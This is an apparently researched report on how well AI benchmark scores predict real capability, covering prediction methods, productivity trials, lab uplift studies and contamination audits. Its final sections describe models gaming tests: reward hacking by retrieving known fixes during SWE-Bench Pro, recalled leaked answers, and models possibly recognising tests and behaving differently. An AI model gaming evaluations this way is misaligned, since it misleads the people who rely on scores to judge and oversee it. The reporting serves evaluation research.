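μ is the overall average, a_m is how far the model is above or below it, and c_b is the same for the benchmark. The u terms are the model's values on the two factors, and the v terms are how much the benchmark depends on each factor. The program finds the best u terms with the v terms fixed, then the best v terms with the u terms fixed, and repeats. A penalty on large values limits how closely it can fit noise. BenchPress also estimates a_m for each model, so it describes a model with three numbers, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos speak of two.

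In the main test, BenchPress predicted a hidden half of each model's known scores from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points. Repeated runs of the same benchmark can differ by 1 to 3 points, and a change in the testing software can move a score by more than 5. BenchPress's predictions are therefore typically about as far from the published scores as another laboratory's run of the benchmark might be.

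The predictions also preserve most rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. With no minimum difference, the figure fell to 84%.

GPT-5.5 did even better at the same task when given the names of the models and benchmarks, with a median error of 3.5 points. Its median error rose to 4.7 points when the names were hidden, so some of its advantage may have come from published scores or model reputations it had memorized.

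### Five tests instead of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the first ARC-AGI puzzle set. Predictions based on a model's scores on these five, or on as many of them as developers had reported, had a median error of 3.9 points. The median error was 4.6 points with a set of five cheaper tests.

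This result makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The search picked the five tests that worked best on the same table used to measure the error. The calculation also counts the known test scores as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so these make up at most about a sixth of its predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the figures measure how well five scores reconstruct this table, and shouldn't be taken as estimates for a permanent test set.

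Another test of BenchPress covered 27 models and used only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians include the known scores, counted as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the median of all 30 errors is about the fifth or sixth smallest of the 20 real errors, so more than two thirds of the real predictions have larger errors than that median. Counting more known scores as zero errors explains part of the fall from 4.8 to 2.6.

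The 27 models also exclude the newest releases in the table, because predicting those would have used almost all the data. The test therefore shows that the method worked for models up to GPT-5.1, released in 2025, but not how well it would work for a model trained with methods unlike earlier ones.

### When BenchPress predictions fail

Errors in predicting a model's scores vary by a factor of about 40 across models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared possible causes, in some cases by removing part of the data and measuring how much the predictions got worse. Errors were larger for weaker models, models that don't reason step by step before answering, models with few known scores, and models whose pattern of results wasn't similar to any other model's. Using only old models to predict new ones also made the errors larger.

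A benchmark's scores were harder to predict when they varied widely across models, when few models had taken the benchmark, or when no other benchmark gave closely related results. Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference to accuracy. For example, BenchPress could predict a mathematics score about as well without other mathematics tests. This agrees with Epoch's finding that correlations are almost as high across categories as within them.

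Some of these warning signs are visible before anyone runs the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained another program to estimate the error of each prediction from the amount of related data and how much several prediction methods disagreed. For the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.8 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and use the budget to run the tests whose predicted scores are less reliable.

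Like PACE, BenchPress is least reliable for models whose pattern of abilities has no close match in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest adding facts about such a model's design and training data, but developers often keep these details secret.

### PACE and its 14 models

BenchPress predicts a model's overall score on one benchmark from its scores on others. PACE works with individual questions, using 100 cheap test items to estimate a model's score on an agentic benchmark. To choose the items, Song and colleagues searched more than 40,000 candidates for those on which models with high scores on the target benchmark also did well.

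They chose two groups of items. For the first, they took the items with the strongest rank correlation with the target, whether positive or negative. For the second, they multiplied the strength of that correlation by the item's leverage, which measures how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results, and took the items with the highest products. They fitted a regression to each group and took a weighted average of the two predictions. An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. To account for this, they redrew the tasks at random many times and fitted the regressions to all the resulting scores.

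The average error of 3.8 points conceals large differences between the four benchmarks. (SWT-Bench asks models to write tests that expose software faults.)

| Benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

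SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the worst ranking. This can happen when models' scores are close together. If 14 models were spread evenly between 70% and 80%, someone who guessed 75% for all of them would be off by about 2.5 points on average, but the guesses would be useless for choosing between them. A buyer needs to know the ranking as well as the error.

Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 a task, or about $595 for all 500 tasks, while an item from most of the cheap tests costs less than two cents. More items would improve the predictions only slightly, since the error was 4.0 points with 25 items and 3.3 with 400.

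The main constraint is the small number of models. With 13 models to learn from and more than 40,000 items to choose from, dozens of items could have a rank correlation above 0.8 with the target by chance. A standard regression method that Song and colleagues tried for comparison matched the GAIA scores of the 14 models with an error of 0.02 points, but was off by 8.6 points when predicting a model it had not seen. PACE overfits much less, but without the random redrawing of tasks, its rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.67 to 0.39.

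Eleven of the 14 models share a developer with at least one other model in the set (for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or Kimi K2 and K2.5). When Song and colleagues left one of these out, they could still use the related model's scores to predict it, so predictions could be worse for a new company's first model.

PACE is stronger evidence in one respect than a table that covers many years, because all 14 of its models date from 2025 or 2026, so differences in release date can't explain as much of the agreement. The models still vary in size and in how much their developers spent on them, and these differences could raise or lower many scores together.

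Song and colleagues mention two further limits. Developers who know which 100 items are in the test could train their models on them, which would raise the predicted score without making the models better agents. Keeping the items secret or changing them regularly would reduce this risk. All four agentic benchmarks used the same software to run the agents, so the method may work less well with other software.

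### How Epoch calculates its capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. They assume that every model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

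The slope α shows how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 has an expected score of 23%, since its capability on the original scale is 1.60. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, has an expected score of 88%. A much stronger model with a capability of 4 would get 99.8%, and one with 5 would get 99.99%. Those two scores are too close to distinguish the models, so the index has to rely on harder benchmarks to compare them.

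A computer program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests together. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version covers 264 models and uses the 59 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

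Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained 81% of the variation on average, but the program had already used those scores to calculate the index. Some of the errors also depended on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

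Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude did better at software than expected from their general index. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics index for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is within one point of their general index. The scores don't show whether Anthropic achieved this by working on mathematics directly or through more general improvements.

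### From the index to METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR uses a scale that is easier to understand than the ECI, since an employer can't tell from an ECI of 150 what a model can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. If the curve shows an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, the time horizon is one hour.

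Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could predict this figure. They used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 that had enough data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but only about ten models had scores on it.

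METR's tasks were not part of the index when Epoch launched it, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so the agreement between the two isn't circular. But both rely heavily on programming and technical problems, and scores on both rise with release date.

The fitted equation is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Suppose the models' true time horizons were spread evenly between these two values on a logarithmic scale. If the index explained 85% of that variation, its predictions would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5. It is much less useful for comparing leading models, because the top ten at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, a factor of only about two in time horizon.

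The forecasts for slightly newer models were less accurate. According to Aigazine, Epoch used the index in December 2025 to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly double the prediction. But METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this estimate was too uncertain to show that the prediction was wrong.

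This uncertainty grows as models improve. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks, few are hard enough to show where its chance of success falls to 50%, so the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines several such assumptions. One possible correction would cut the 50% time horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. Limiting the tasks to eight hours would lower the time horizons by 10% to 15%.

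By August 2026, Epoch AI had written that the time horizon was closely related to the ECI "before it saturated", so METR's tasks no longer provide a good check on the index for the newest models. Ho and colleagues had extended their trend to October 2028 to get a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks), but nobody can yet test whether the equation holds for tasks that long.

The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that a rise from one time horizon to a much longer one means little if human time doesn't predict whether AI succeeds at tasks between those two lengths. METR itself found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in tasks that involved understanding video.

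*BRIDGE* (2026) extends the scale more cheaply. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many AI models, then converts this into human time using tasks that people have already completed. Researchers can therefore estimate human times for a new benchmark without paying people to do the tasks. *BRIDGE* finds that the time horizon doubles about every six months, which agrees with METR's trend. But the method works only if difficulty and human time are related in the same way on the new tasks, so researchers still need to time people on at least some of them.

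### Abilities that public tables leave out

Even a perfect prediction of a benchmark score would give only another test result, not a direct measurement of capability. BenchPress, PACE and the ECI share the faults of the benchmarks they use. For example, if developers train their models on the questions in a test, BenchPress will predict the inflated score.

The tables are especially sparse in the areas where a regulator would most want information. Of the 133 benchmarks in BenchPress, 70 cover mathematics, coding or agentic tasks. The general ECI uses "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch had to add 34 tests to calculate a separate cybersecurity index. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity index but no general one, because too few of its general scores are available.

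The BenchPress table has only a few tests relevant to dangerous abilities, and they are not typical of the table. CyberGym, which tests hacking skills, is near one end of the smaller factor, so a model's general level alone predicts scores on it less well. A benchmark labelled "Safety" has one of the five lowest weights on the general factor. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no reason to assume that a general score predicts dangerous abilities well.

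A low average error can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose a method predicts hacking scores for 100 models and is off by 3 points for 99 of them, but predicts 30% for the last one when its true score is 80%. The median error is 3 points and the average is 3.5. That is accurate enough for a buyer choosing a model for ordinary work, but a regulator using the predictions to find dangerous models would miss the only one. Badges worn under lead aprons likewise miss the few staff with high doses outside the apron.

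A general score tends to underestimate a model's ability in an area where it is unusually strong. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may have a low ECI even though they are very capable in their own field. A general score is therefore not conservative for someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability. Testing that ability directly would be safer, even when the general score is low.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

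Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), dispute that AI is improving at everything together. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. A computer can run tests on a program or check a proof, but no such check exists for deciding which product a company should build or how to handle a dispute between colleagues.

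Such a gap could plausibly arise because developers can use an automatic check to reward a model for right answers millions of times, while human judgement is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but its measures mainly cover programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. Epoch's later list of open questions also allows for the possibility that training on checkable tasks now improves performance on everything.

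The high correlations in public scores are compatible with a growing gap, because two scores can be highly correlated while rising at different rates. Suppose three generations of a model score 40, 60 and 80 on a checkable test, and 30, 33 and 36 on an open-ended one. The correlation between the two tests is 1.0, while the gap grows from 10 points to 44.

An index can also hide the difference. In the ECI, a benchmark on which scores rise slowly gets a lower slope, and the model's capability rises as before. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show a long-term gap either, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The raw scores don't show whether there is a gap, because points on different tests aren't comparable.

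The BenchPress table includes some tests that rely on human preferences or detailed grading, and these also have positive weights on the general factor. Better models therefore tend to do better on at least some tasks that are harder to check. To measure whether the gap is growing, people would have to give several generations of models the same open-ended work and judge the results against a fixed standard. Epoch AI points to one test that comes close, the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with what human freelancers delivered.

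## Trials and field studies of whether test scores carry over to real work

Correlations among test scores can't show how much an AI model helps someone at work, so researchers have to time people on real tasks, ask experts to judge finished work, or see what novices can do in a laboratory. For models from 2024 and 2025, such studies mostly found that AI helped less than its test scores suggested.

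### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

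The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models then available. METR calculated the change in working time:

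S = (average time with AI) / (average time without AI) − 1

AI increased the time the developers took by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, 34 economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

The unadjusted averages showed a larger slowdown, of 34%. The developers estimated that the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and METR corrected for this. With only 246 tasks, such chance differences can change the result considerably.

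At the time, the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That score doesn't predict how much time a developer will save, but anyone who took it as a sign that AI would speed these developers up was wrong, because AI slowed them down. The benchmark doesn't measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also think AI had little to add because the developers knew their projects so well, and because much of what matters in such projects isn't written down.

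Because a coin flip decided when developers could use AI, the trial is good evidence that AI caused the slowdown for these developers, projects and tools. It doesn't show how AI affects people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with large time savings there. Two earlier experiments that they cite found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on tasks that researchers had made up. In the experiment that found 56%, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that AI models had probably seen many times in training.

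Other studies of real workplaces found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review. Such counts can mislead. In METR's trial, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they also wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length. They therefore produced about a quarter more lines per hour, and a study that counted lines would have reported a productivity gain where METR found a loss.

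### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. METR (2026) reported these estimates, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
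| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, partly because of what participants said in interviews, but it calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

The main difficulty was that developers had come to rely on AI. More of them refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without it, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

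Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take the same time by hand. AI would cut the time by 10% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three, an average saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. The coin flip can't correct this because it applies only to tasks that developers submit. Unworn badges cause a similar problem in hospitals, since the people who don't wear them may be the ones with the highest doses.

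Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

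Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Those developers thought they worked about 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was 1.5 times too high. If the survey's participants made the same error, those who reported working three times as fast were really working twice as fast. Nobody has checked whether the error has stayed the same as the tools improved.

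### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a model has fixed a bug. In a real project, maintainers also read the code before deciding whether to accept a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review AI-written fixes as they would any other contribution.

The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 265 of them had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them which fixes came from models.

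Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this correction, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have added about half of the fixes that passed the tests to the project.

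The standard error understates the uncertainty because METR treated the 68% as exact. With 47 human fixes, the real figure could be about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap roughly 18 to 30 points. Even 18 points is a large error for someone who reads a score of 60% as "fixes 60% of real bugs".

Some rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the original problem. The reasons for rejection also differed between models with almost the same score. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality. Under Prentice's condition, that difference counts against the benchmark as a proxy for real work.

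A higher score didn't always bring more acceptable code either. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes. They rejected most of the additional passing fixes for poor quality. This is milder than the surrogate paradox, in which the real outcome gets worse even though the proxy improves.

METR also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result is fragile. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than benchmark scores.

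Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that a project's tests may check for one particular solution and reject others that work. METR had maintainers review some fixes that failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem out of 27. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but overall the benchmark's scores for these models were clearly too high.

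The acceptance rate can understate what a model can do, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Reviewing finished code is cheaper than running a trial, but it doesn't measure how much time a developer saves.

As a rough illustration, suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and trying AI first takes 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the AI's code is good enough half the time, the average is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, a saving of 17%. If it is good enough only a quarter of the time, the average is 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, a loss of 8%. Because automatic tests can overstate the success rate, someone who relies on them can expect AI to save time when it actually adds time. METR writes that the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments perhaps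 makes the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test is a written test about practical problems in virus research. In 2025, the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. A regulator might conclude from this score that AI could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work.

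Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that conclusion in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks representing steps in virus research. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

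| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical single task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the main result, and its percentages represent four people with AI and five without. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for a benefit and ignores possible harm. For the last row, the researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helped with a typical task.

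AI did seem to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI made a difference to the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete them without AI and 27% with it. That is a ratio of 2.25, which falls within the interval in the first row. Because so few people in either group completed the tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require more than 600 participants.

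In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices similar models but tested them at a computer, on eight sets of written and programming problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

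The two studies used overlapping sets of models, and the interval for written problems lies just above the interval for a typical laboratory task. The written tests therefore seem to have overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. But the ratios aren't directly comparable. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio for that task would have been only 1.8. A fourfold improvement was possible only on harder tasks.

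The figure of 4.16 also warrants some caution. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 worked on the programming problems. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices using them did, so people can fail to use a model's full ability even in a written test. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and their only training was a four-hour introduction. Practice may not solve this quickly, since people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things as well as read about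 them.

Whether a test result is too high or too low therefore depends on who might use the model. The written score was too high for an untrained person in 2025, which is the safer error for a regulator trying to prevent misuse. The laboratory result could be too low for a skilled user, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. They also note that newer AI systems built for biology make fewer mistakes. However, their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder.

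The trial's last session was in August 2025, and the results were published in February 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the final weeks. The result therefore applies to one generation of models, and a regulator can't assume that later models would also give novices so little help.

### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies want to know whether AI is speeding up their own research, because a system that helped build better successors could make AI progress much faster. Two indicators that are easy to measure are the share of a company's code that AI writes and the amount of code its staff produce.

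According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September.

Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and says that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. As of October, then, the share of code written by AI overstated how much AI had sped up research.

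One likely reason is that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Another is that writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up a share c of researchers' time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/k)

If coding is 30% of the work and AI makes it eight times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.36. Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.43, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

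By contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

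The two accounts may be less contradictory than they look. Research takes months to show up in finished models, so a speed-up that began in the summer might not have been visible when Google wrote its October report. AI could also play a major part in the work without having significantly raised the overall pace. The number of releases can't show which account is right, because it is another easily measured proxy, and a company can release several versions of a model without doing research faster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more computers. Google's report remains the better evidence because it addresses the pace of research directly, but it covers an earlier period than Kavukcuoglu's remarks.

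Anthropic reports a clearer effect in *When AI builds itself*, which says that the company is handing more and more of its AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the increase in each researcher's output. He concluded that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled it, though some of his colleagues disagree.

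The conclusion depends on how much research benefits from additional code. In one common kind of economic model, research output is proportional to

C^α × O^(1−α)

where C is the amount of code, O is all other work, and α is the importance of code, from 0 to 1. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^α. That is 2 if α is one third, but only 1.5 if α is one fifth. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the useful amount of code has risen only fourfold, and with α at one third the gain falls from 2 to 1.6. The extra lines that developers wrote in METR's first trial are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments need computing power as well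 as people.

In its analysis of OpenAI's public Codex project, Epoch AI has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would otherwise have taken more than 24 hours, by these estimates. This measure is less sensitive to wordy code than a line count, but it depends on the models' estimates being accurate. It also can't show whether anyone would have considered the changes worth making by hand.

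A company could get better evidence by choosing at random which research teams use AI and comparing their results after several months. It would have to persuade some of its researchers to give up their AI tools for that long, and METR had trouble getting developers to work without AI even for single tasks.

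## Audits and incidents in which test scores misled

Gamma rays scatter in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, though people can spoil the measurement, as doctors do when they leave their badges off. In AI evaluation, developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, and the model itself may recognise the test and behave differently.

Some errors in test scores are random noise, which an evaluator can reduce by repeating the test and averaging the results. Others change how scores relate to ability. If one of two equally able models has seen the answers, it will score higher every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

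### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on text copied from the web, which includes many published benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test questions get into training data, such as through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Some developers also include test questions deliberately. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases can remain.

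In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the same test, with the correct answers. Two of them reproduced a typo, "examble", from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

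The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, treating every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
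| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The correction moves ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, from first place to last. But it is harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. If each model could have solved two thirds of its leaked questions unaided, ERNIE would still narrowly come first. The audit therefore shows that ERNIE's score is unreliable, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. Because the matching rule is strict, the audit may also have missed some questions that the models had seen.

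Leaks affect the leading models too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce details of the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. For one task, Gemini did both when given only the task's identification number.

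Such knowledge is especially useful when a benchmark's tests require something the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally good programmer without that memory would probably have failed. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

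### Answers found during the test

A model can also look up an answer while taking the test. In SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, models must make changes that programmers have already made to real software projects. An agent with internet access can often find the finished code.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix. Jain works at Cursor, a code editor company that also makes its own model, Composer. When Cursor removed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a point.

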